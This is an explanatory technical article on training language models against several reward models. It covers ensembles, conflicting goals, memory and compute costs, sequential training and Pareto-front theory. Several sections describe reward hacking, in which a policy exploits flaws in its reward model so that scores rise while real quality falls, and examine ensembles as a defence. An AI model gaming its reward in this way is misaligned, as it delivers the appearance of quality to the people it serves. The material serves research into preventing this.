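# Training a language model against several reward models at once: ensembles, conflicting signals and the cost of multi-reward optimisation

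## Reward models, and why a training run may use several

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using passages from the web. They then put it through post-training, which is further training meant to make it useful to people who ask it things. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

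A rule or test can compute some rewards, such as whether the final answer matches the known one, the code passes its tests, or the text stays under a length limit. No such test exists for helpfulness or tact, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use it to score those qualities. Most developers end up with several scores they care about, but each extra reward model takes memory and tuning, and a policy trained for several goals at once can do worse at each than a policy trained for that goal alone.

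### From pairs of answers to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each pair records only which of two answers the contractor preferred.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such pairs into scores. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, it assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of a score r, this becomes

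P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% for the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so confident mistakes account for most of the adjustment.

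Two features of the formula cause trouble when there are several reward models. First, the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no probability, so a 4 from one model need not mean the same as a 4 from another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to add a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero before they could compare their reward models. Second, the size of the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, not how much the difference is worth.

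The judgements are noisy, too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the choices of some groups of labellers predicted those of an excluded group with just under 70% accuracy.

### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

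The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the model it started as. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The divergence is multiplied by β, a weight the developer sets, so an answer that has become ten times as likely adds a penalty of about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. According to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models on checkable rewards now switch the penalty off.

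The algorithms that carry out this search rely on the advantage, which is how much better or worse an answer scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger advantage having a stronger effect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes its baseline from another model, which learns to predict the expected reward at each token (a word or piece of a word). PPO also limits each update. Once an answer's probability has moved beyond a set range in the desired direction, the update gives no further push in that direction.

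Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the predicting model. This is attractive because that model is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects when several rewards are combined into one score.

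Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without any training. Researchers like it for experiments because they can calculate how far it moves from the starting model. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

### Reward hacking

A policy trained this way can exploit mistakes in the reward model. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimisation, and it means that the measured reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. For years the evidence was mostly anecdotal, because measuring the loss of quality properly would take many human judgements.

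Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a simulation to avoid the expense of human labels. They treated the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies, using PPO and best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

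The gold score rose and then fell with distance from the starting model. It followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

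The gold score declined less when the proxies were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Surprisingly, the KL penalty had only the effect of stopping earlier. The gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

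They offer two main explanations. Part of any high proxy score is luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. That alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never drop. The drop probably comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and keeps doing so even when answers are much longer than readers want.

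The simulation used GPT-3-era models, which are now dated, and a gold model that only imitates human preferences. Its central curve has still held up reasonably well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw the same divergence with real human data in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the two reward models' scores for the policy began to diverge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model.

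Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train policies. The best gold score they could reach grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data, the full range they tested, raises that square root by about 40%. Adding labels for a single reward model therefore protects against overoptimisation only slowly, which is one reason to try a second reward model.

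### One goal or several

A second reward model can serve either of two purposes, and almost everything that follows depends on which.

A second reward model may estimate the same goal as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models had different seeds for pretraining on general text, they ranked a different answer first out of 16 candidates more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant dialogue. Since the models were all estimating the same goal, a disagreement meant that at least one was wrong, and a developer can use that as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

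A second reward model may instead score a different goal. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness comparisons came from conversations in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Noise cannot explain this, because a reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time. To do much worse, it must systematically rank answers the wrong way round. For example, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is the more harmful one. These rewards conflict, meaning that a change that raises one tends to lower the other. More data will not make the two scores agree, since both may already be accurate.

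Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict. Bai and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on both sets of comparisons could learn to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Developers who use a single reward model still have to choose between goals. InstructGPT's developers told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

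When labellers disagree in about a quarter of cases, some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some probably comes from wanting different things from an answer. Pooling their judgements treats all of it as error.

### Four ways of using several scores

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. The developer multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and trains on the total as a single reward. The weights determine how much a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another.

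An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models for the same goal into one. For example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses five reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds. The combined score may be the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Sequential training is split into stages, each with its own prompts and reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had a long stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems before more general training. The risk is that the model forgets in a later stage what it learned in an earlier one.

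The remaining method is to train several copies of the model, each specialising in one reward or domain, and merge these specialists afterwards. One way to merge them is to combine their network parameters. Another is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a specialist teacher rates every token. A token gets a positive advantage if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists in this way, and that DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each.

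Descriptions of training runs are often unclear about where the rewards are combined. Several rewards may apply to the same answer, as when a reply to a maths problem earns points for being correct, for its format and for being short. The rewards then trade off within that one answer, and someone must decide how many points for brevity are worth one point for accuracy.

In mixed training, each batch contains prompts from several domains, and each prompt may have its own reward, such as a test suite for a coding question or a reward model for a request for advice. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. If each answer receives only one score, there are no scores to add together, although the share of prompts from each domain acts much like a weight. The rewards can still conflict because they all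 update the same network. Gradient conflict occurs when the updates from two rewards point in partly opposite directions, so that their inner product is negative.

When a training run applies different rewards in successive stages, no batch combines them, so there are no weights to set. Instead, the order and length of the stages partly determine how much each reward influences the model.

This example, with invented numbers, shows why it matters how two rewards for the same answer are combined. A user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Answer A gives full details, including quantities. Answer B names the products to keep apart and explains why. Answer C declines to discuss it. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 10, and the last three columns give the weighted sum for three choices of weights, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

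| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 30:70 | 50:50 | 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full details | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B, warning with reasons | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C, refusal | 1 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The refusal wins when helpfulness and harmlessness are weighted 30:70, the warning at 50:50 and the full details at 70:30. The warning (B), which most people would probably want, wins only when helpfulness has between 37.5% and about 57% of the weight. The scale of the scores matters as much as the weights. If the harmlessness model's scores were twice as large, the refusal would also win at 50:50, by 9.5 to 9, even though nobody had decided that safety should count for more.

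If both columns instead came from reward models trained on the same helpfulness comparisons, the 9 and the 2 for answer A would mean that one of the models was badly wrong, rather than that A involved a trade-off. A cautious developer might then use the lower score for each answer, which favours B.

Evidence on these methods includes records of the hardware and working time an extra score takes, which don't show whether the resulting model is any better. Theory can show what must follow if its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single choice, but they usually use small models and often a simulated gold reward. Developers' reports of their own runs show what worked at full scale, but so much changes between runs that the reports rarely show which change was responsible.

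## What extra reward models cost in memory, computing time and tuning

Every reward model in a training run takes up memory and has to score every answer the policy generates. If it measures a separate goal, someone must also decide how much weight to give that goal. The memory needed is easy to calculate, and several teams have timed the scoring. Few measurements of tuning effort have been published, so most claims about it are assertions.

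### Memory

Developers commonly store a model's weights at 2 bytes per parameter. *HybridFlow* (2024), which describes software for this kind of training, gives 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Nvidia reasoning models, with policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. At 2 bytes per parameter, the larger policy's weights need 28 GB and the reward model's about 144 GB. Five such reward models would need 720 GB, which would fill nine 80 GB GPUs (the processors that run the training) and leave no memory for computation.

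The comparison understates the policy's memory use, because a model in training also has to store its gradients and the optimiser's records, while a reward model only scores. With the Adam optimiser, a common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or 224 GB for the 14-billion-parameter policy. One 72-billion-parameter reward model needs less memory than that, but five need more than three times as much as the policy.

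Smaller teams run out of memory sooner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models because it would have required loading all three at once. Coste and colleagues call extra ensemble members "relatively inexpensive", but they are comparing them with pretraining a larger model. Their biggest reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, so five of them needed only about 13 GB.

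Moving models in and out of memory saves space but takes time. *HybridFlow* cites a case in which transferring the weights of a 70-billion-parameter policy between two sets of GPUs took up to 36.4% of each training step.

### Time spent scoring

A policy needs one pass through the network for each token it writes. An ordinary reward model reads the finished answer in a single pass, so scoring is much faster than writing. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing takes more than 68.4% of running time, leaving less than a third for scoring and updating combined. Longer answers raise the share spent on writing. In the second training stage of the two Cantonese reasoning models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger.

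Simple checkable rewards add almost no computing time. In the first stage of the same project, computing the rewards for all 150 steps took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours) of a run that lasted nearly three hours.

For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 64 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a step time of 50 to 75 seconds, of which scoring with a reward model takes 5 to 8. These round figures are probably best treated as estimates. At that rate, four more reward models the same size as the first, run one after another on the same GPUs, would lengthen each step by about 40%. Running them side by side would avoid the delay but require more GPUs.

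*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave one GPU in eight to a 7-billion-parameter reward model and let it start processing answers while the policy was still generating them. This cut the time needed to reach the target reward from 4,200 to 3,500 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and from 13,000 to 10,000 minutes for a 3-billion-parameter one. The savings suggest that, without the overlap, waiting for scores took about a sixth of the larger policy's training time and almost a quarter of the smaller one's, where the reward model was larger than the policy.

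*LASeR* (2024) reports that training on the average score of several reward models took twice as long as its own method, which picks one of them for each batch.

These figures may understate the computing time that newer reward models need. According to *WeChat-YATT* (2025), developers can replace the single-pass scorer with a generative model, which writes out its judgement and may reason at length first. Such a model generates its output token by token, as the policy does, so adding a second or third one could lengthen a training step by far more than 10%.

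### Waiting for the slowest check

Mixed training can also delay updates, even if each answer receives only one score. An update that uses the whole batch cannot start until every answer has its score, so it has to wait for the slowest check. Comparing a final number with the known answer is almost instant, while running a program through its tests can take minutes. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for training Nemotron-Cascade on one domain at a time.

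They timed the code checks on eight machines, with 128 problems per batch and eight answers to each problem. Checking a batch took 1,172 seconds on average, or 416 seconds when the checks ran asynchronously, alongside other work. If all 64 GPUs stood idle for those 416 seconds, each update would waste more than seven GPU-hours. Maths answers in the same batch would wait just as long. But the timings come from a code-only stage, so the loss in a mixed run is an inference.

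Splitting up the domains doesn't eliminate the wait for long answers, because answers to similar prompts also vary in length. The larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model averaged about 3,700 tokens per answer, but a few answers reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the elapsed time.

Developers can also keep the batch mixed and let the policy train on answers it wrote before its latest update. Yan and colleagues found that a lag of five steps could slow learning and lower the final quality. They instead started a few more prompts than the batch needed, updated on the first answers to finish, and carried the rest forward. That change alone cut the 7-billion-parameter run from 4,200 minutes to 2,700. About a fifth of the answers arrived late, nearly all of them by a single step.

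*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a simpler remedy. It combines multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output in one training stage, partly because answers in all three take similar times to write and check. Waiting is therefore a problem mainly when a stage mixes fast tasks with slow ones.

### Tuning

A weighted sum of three rewards has two free weights, because scaling all three weights equally does not change which answer scores highest. Trying four settings for each free weight takes 4 × 4 = 16 runs. Five rewards have four free weights, so the same search takes 4⁴ = 256 runs. The larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model used 1,223 GPU-hours in its second stage, so 16 runs of that size would take nearly 20,000 GPU-hours. A team would presumably search with smaller models or shorter runs and hope that the best weights also work for the full run.

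That is a calculation, and few teams publish how much computing time their searches used. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 775 GPU-hours of failed attempts, on top of 1,697 for the reinforcement learning that worked. Badly chosen reward settings may not have caused those failures, but the figure gives some idea of how much a published training time can leave out.

Developers may have to tune penalties as well as the weights on each reward. Nemotron-Cascade uses three different penalties for answers that slip into another language. When a reward model does the scoring, such an answer receives 10 less than the lowest score in the batch, because the scores have no lower limit. In maths it receives −1. In code, a penalty of −1 harmed performance, so it receives 0, the same as a wrong answer.

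Combining two rewards took more design work. The dedicated reasoning models were trained to give good answers that also obeyed an instruction, such as a word limit. The reward model's scores were standardised within each group of answers, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and added to the point for obeying the instruction. An answer that broke the instruction got no reward, however good it was otherwise.

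An ensemble of reward models for a single goal needs less tuning. Coste and colleagues point out that using the lowest score as the reward leaves no weight to set. When they instead subtracted a penalty for disagreement, most reasonable penalty sizes worked. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well in most cases, and both did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

Using smaller reward models saves memory but can require more tuning. Five 14-billion-parameter reward models take about as much memory as one with 72 billion, but each ranks answers less accurately. The Nemotron-Cascade team's 14-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.2 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, and their 72-billion-parameter model scored 95.2. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. With a KL penalty, the best checkpoint before collapse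 came at step 350, and two further adjustments moved it to step 950. Training against the largest reward model was stable without the penalty or the adjustments.

### Cheaper ensembles

Most of the memory in an ensemble of reward models holds nearly identical copies of a large network. This network, often called the encoder, turns an answer into a list of numbers (its features), and a small output layer, or head, computes the score from them. If the encoder has M parameters and the head has L, then k separate reward models have k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on one shared encoder have M + kL. The encoder may have billions of parameters and a head a few thousand, so sharing the encoder saves nearly all the memory that the extra models would need.

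Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with three heads. They started each head from different random values, trained the encoder and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores. The model has M + kL parameters, where M is the size of the encoder, k the number of heads and L the size of each head, and it computes all its scores in one forward pass per answer. Ahmed and colleagues claim "tremendous savings" in memory and time, but the main text gives no measurements in gigabytes or hours. They trained each of the three separate models for three passes through the data and the shared model for only one, so the shared model needed about a ninth of the training. Sharing the encoder accounts for a factor of three, and the shorter schedule accounts for the other factor of three.

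*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports measurements for a 2-billion-parameter model trained in two stages. The first stage trained the whole model with one head, which took 51 hours and 12.68 GB of GPU memory. The second froze the encoder and trained ten heads on it, which took 7 hours and 6.12 GB. The paper attributes the sevenfold reduction in time to freezing the encoder, but the second stage also ran for half as many steps, so it was only about 3.6 times as fast per step. Because the second stage depends on the first, the full procedure takes 58 hours, compared with roughly 510 for training ten separate models in full. Storing ten separate models would take about 90 GB.

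Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to let the ensemble members differ a little more. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices 8 wide, that means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If each member's adapter has A parameters in total, the ensemble has M + kL + kA. Adapters alone worked poorly because the underlying model had never learned to score answers. The team therefore first trained the whole encoder with three heads on one dataset, then trained a separate adapter and head for each member on another.

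LoRA saves memory but not scoring time. Each adapter changes the calculation inside the encoder, so each ensemble member needs its own pass. *Soft Specialists* (2026) describes how to run these passes in parallel over one copy of the frozen model, which shortens the wait, although every pass must still be computed.

A fourth design, WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024), averages the weights of several reward models and uses the result as one model. It needs no more memory or scoring time than a single reward model, but the developer still has to train each of the original models.

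The table shows these designs for five reward models of 72 billion parameters, assuming each adapter has 0.5% as many parameters as the encoder.

| Design | Memory for weights | Passes per answer | Scores per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 720 GB | 5 | 5 |
| One encoder, five heads | 144 GB | 1 | 5 |
| One encoder, five LoRA adapters | about 148 GB | 5 | 5 |
| Five models averaged into one | 144 GB | 1 | 1 |

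### What the savings give up

Averaging the reward models' weights leaves a single score, so training can no longer use disagreement between the models as a warning, either by taking the lowest score or by penalising the spread. The models must also have the same architecture, and averaging generally works only if they started from the same pretrained model.

Reward heads that share an encoder give scores that are less independent than they look. Each head computes only a weighted sum of the encoder's features. Once the encoder is frozen, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in those weights, so it has no separate local minima for different heads to settle in. Heads trained on the same comparisons therefore move towards the same solution, and differ mainly because training stops before they reach it. If the features do not distinguish a true claim from a fluent false one, every head will miss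 the difference.

Adapters can change the features, which may be why Zhang and colleagues got better results with them. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, policies trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 (±0.12) and those trained with shared-encoder heads scored 4.20 (±0.10), so the margins of error overlap. All these shared designs start from one pretrained model, while Eisenstein and colleagues got their better ensembles by pretraining the members separately, which takes the most computing time.

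Researchers still use designs in which ensemble members share part of the model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, covers ensembles of heads and of LoRA adapters. It also includes a method that randomly switches off some of the final features several times and compares the results. *POETS* (2026) uses a shared trunk with separate branches for policies. Its ensemble added 7.7% to computing time, and members beyond the eighth brought almost no improvement.

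Others try to make the members differ. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains five adapters with different sizes, learning rates and samples of the data, and attaches them to different parts of the network. This adds little overhead, but forced variety can make the members worse. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tested a penalty that pushed apart models derived from the same parent. The penalty more than doubled their spread but made each model less accurate, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. Models trained from independent seeds kept more spread and made better pooled predictions. The experiment used language models that predict text, so the result may not apply to reward models.

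### What sequential training saves and adds

Training on one reward at a time saves memory because only the current stage's reward model has to be loaded. Slower code tests don't delay fast maths checks, and there are no reward weights to tune. Each stage can also have its own settings. Nemotron-Cascade allowed answers of 12,000 tokens when training on human preferences and up to 48,000 for code, where it also doubled the learning rate.

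Finding those settings also takes work. The larger Nemotron-Cascade model was trained for about 800 steps on human preferences, about 800 on instruction following across two stages, and then 100 to 200 in each of two maths stages, before code and software repair. Developers also have to choose the order, and these five kinds of training can be arranged in 120 ways. The Nemotron-Cascade developers put human preferences before instruction following in the first version and reversed the two in the second, where they write that no single order is best for every model.

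Some stages also need more than one reward. In the first Nemotron-Cascade, training on instructions alone made answers worse in other respects, so the reasoning models needed the large reward model in that stage too. For the second, the developers left it out to save computing. This reduced memory use and scoring time in that stage, but they had to rely on later stages to repair the damage.

Sequential training can also take more wall-clock time. A team with enough GPUs can run 16 weight settings in parallel, but sequential stages must run in order because each starts from the model the previous one produced. Changing an early stage may therefore mean repeating all the later ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* says that its sequential approach reduces engineering complexity, which is plausible, but it gives no total training time for a mixed run to compare it with. *LASeR* reports a timed comparison,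 but for training on several reward models in turn rather than on separate domains. Training this way took three times as long as picking one reward model per batch, and longer than averaging all their scores.

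## What theory predicts about pooling scores and combining goals

If two reward models estimate the same goal, averaging them reduces the errors they make independently but not the errors they share. If they measure different goals, an ideal policy can serve both, giving up only as much of each as the conflict between them requires. Real training falls short of that ideal, for reasons that the mathematics only partly describes.

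### How an error in the score reaches the policy

The usual training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model, r(y) is its score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by e², or about 7.4. The arbitrary zero point of the scores does no harm here, because shifting them all changes only Z.

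Errors in the score enter the same exponent, so overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive an exact expression for the gold reward a policy loses by training on a flawed score. The loss depends on exp(error/β), which is why a weak KL penalty makes reward hacking so much worse.

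Averaging several reward models can suppress an error that only one of them makes, as an invented example shows. Suppose one answer in a million from the starting model contains an oddity that a reward model overrates by 10 points, while every other answer scores 0. With β = 0.5, the oddity's odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, and the ideal policy produces it 99.8% of the time. If that reward model is averaged with four others that give the oddity 0, its score drops to 2, its odds rise only 55-fold, and it appears in about 55 answers per million. The policy produces the oddity 14% of the time if three of the five reward models make the mistake, and 99.8% of the time if all five do.

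### The ensemble theorem

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result about averaging the scores of n reward models drawn independently from one source, such as repeated runs of the same training procedure. As n grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on this average approaches that of a policy trained on the average score of all the reward models the source could produce. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves the upper bound on the gap.

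If the source produces reward models whose average score equals the gold reward, the ensemble leads to the right policy. Otherwise it converges just as reliably on a wrong one. Changing the random seed makes the reward models independent draws from the source, but doesn't make their average correct.

The proof assumes that all scores are bounded and that training finds the exact optimum. It covers only the mean, so it does not apply to ensembles that use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

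The guarantee is also very loose when the KL penalty is weak. The limit on the gap contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2B/β)/β, where B is the largest absolute score. For scores between −1 and 1, that is about 7 when β is 1 and about 5 billion when β is 0.1. A gold reward on the same scale can differ by at most 2 between any two policies, so when β is 0.1 the guarantee adds no information for any ensemble a developer could build.

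Exact optimisation is a strong assumption too. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summarisation and safety, PPO and GRPO gained substantially less reward than the theoretical maximum at every distance from the starting model. Best-of-n came close, but at the largest distance it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. They did not test ensembles. The theorem gives a sound reason to expect averaging to help, but it can't predict how much a particular training run will gain.

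### What averaging leaves behind

A small extension of the proof shows how much shared errors matter. The squared error of an average of n scores is 1/n² times a sum over all pairs of reward models, including each model paired with itself, of the product of their errors. When the errors are independent and average zero, the products for different models cancel out. Only the n self-pairings remain, each contributing the error variance σ² of one reward model, which gives σ²/n. If the errors of any two models instead have correlation ρ, the other n(n − 1) pairings contribute ρσ² each, and the total becomes

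σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The table gives the fraction of a single reward model's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Correlation of errors, ρ | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

If the errors of the reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. The second model removes 25% of the original variance, while all the models after the fifth together remove at most 10%. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so five models reduce it by about 23%.

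Making the reward models less alike can therefore reduce variance more than adding members. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 in an ensemble of five cuts the remaining variance from 0.6 to 0.36, whereas doubling the ensemble cuts it only to 0.55. Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors in real ensembles. The relevant correlation is also the one on answers the policy moves towards during training, which may be higher than on ordinary answers if all the reward models learned the same shortcut.

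### Different goals and the Pareto front

When reward models measure different goals, the developer has to choose a trade-off, because averaging the scores can't remove the conflict between the goals. Theory can at least rule out wasteful trade-offs, where another option would improve one goal without making any other worse.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard definitions for language models. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the average rewards of all such policies make up the Pareto front. Along the front, doing better on one goal means doing worse on another.

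A weighted sum with positive weights always leads to a point on the front. If some other policy dominated the winner, it would have a higher weighted sum, and the winner would not have won. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the version for language models as the weighted sum of the average rewards minus one charge for moving away from the starting model. When that charge is the KL penalty, the best policy for two goals is

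π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(w₁r₁(y)/β) × e^(w₂r₂(y)/β) / Z

Halving a goal's weight has the same effect on its factor as doubling β. A policy trained at 50:50 can therefore score lower on a goal than a specialist trained on that goal alone with the same β, simply because the goal's reward has half the weight relative to the penalty.

Weighted sums can reach every point on the front if policies can be random. Given any two policies, a third can pick one of them at random for each prompt and answer as that policy would. With even odds, its average rewards lie halfway between theirs, and other odds give the other points on the line between them. The set of achievable average rewards is therefore convex, so each point on its outer edge is the best one for some choice of weights.

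The argument fails if a policy must always make the same choice. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which weighted sums then miss some of the Pareto-optimal options. Suppose, in the earlier household cleaners example, that the warning scored only 4 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, while full details scored 9 and 2 and a refusal scored 1 and 9. Neither alternative dominates the warning, so it is Pareto-optimal. But it beats full details only when helpfulness has less than 37.5% of the weight, and it beats the refusal only when helpfulness has more than 57%, so no weights select it.

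A model that flips a coin between full details and a refusal would give half its users dangerous instructions and turn away the rest, which few developers would want. By the usual definition it is still better than a model that gives the warning, because its average scores, 5 and 5.5, are both higher. Those averages justify the coin flip only if the scores measure how much each outcome is worth, and scores learned from comparisons do not.

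In mixed training, each prompt has only one reward, so an ideal policy can answer maths problems exactly as a maths specialist would and requests for advice exactly as an advice specialist would. It can therefore match every specialist at once, and the front shrinks to a point. If a mixed run does worse than the specialists, the cause must be the network or the training, not a conflict between the goals.

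### Why real training falls short

Zhong and colleagues prove that weighted sums recover the whole front if the network can represent every distribution over answers and training reaches the maximum for every choice of weights. They describe these conditions as easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies linear networks that make several predictions from one shared layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them, whatever the weights. If it has fewer, the tasks compete for capacity. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces, and weighted sums cannot reach points in the valleys where these surfaces meet. With three tasks and a single shared unit, the point that balances all three lies in such a valley. Hu and colleagues suggest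 choosing at random between networks as a remedy. Language models have far more capacity than these networks but are also expected to do far more, and a result about linear networks can't settle whether that capacity is enough.

Training also proceeds in small steps, each using only answers that the policy already writes. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) derive how one small step on a combined score changes each goal's average reward. The change is roughly the step size times the covariance between that goal's reward and the combined score, measured over the policy's current answers to each prompt. A goal improves if the answers that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

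Suppose a policy answers a maths problem correctly 10% of the time and briefly half the time, and all its correct answers are long. If each reward is 0 or 1, accuracy has a variance of 0.09 and a covariance with brevity of −0.05. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is then 0.09 times accuracy's weight minus 0.05 times brevity's. This is negative when brevity has more than about 64% of the total weight, and above that share each training step lowers accuracy. The model may be able to write short correct answers, but training cannot reward them until it produces some.

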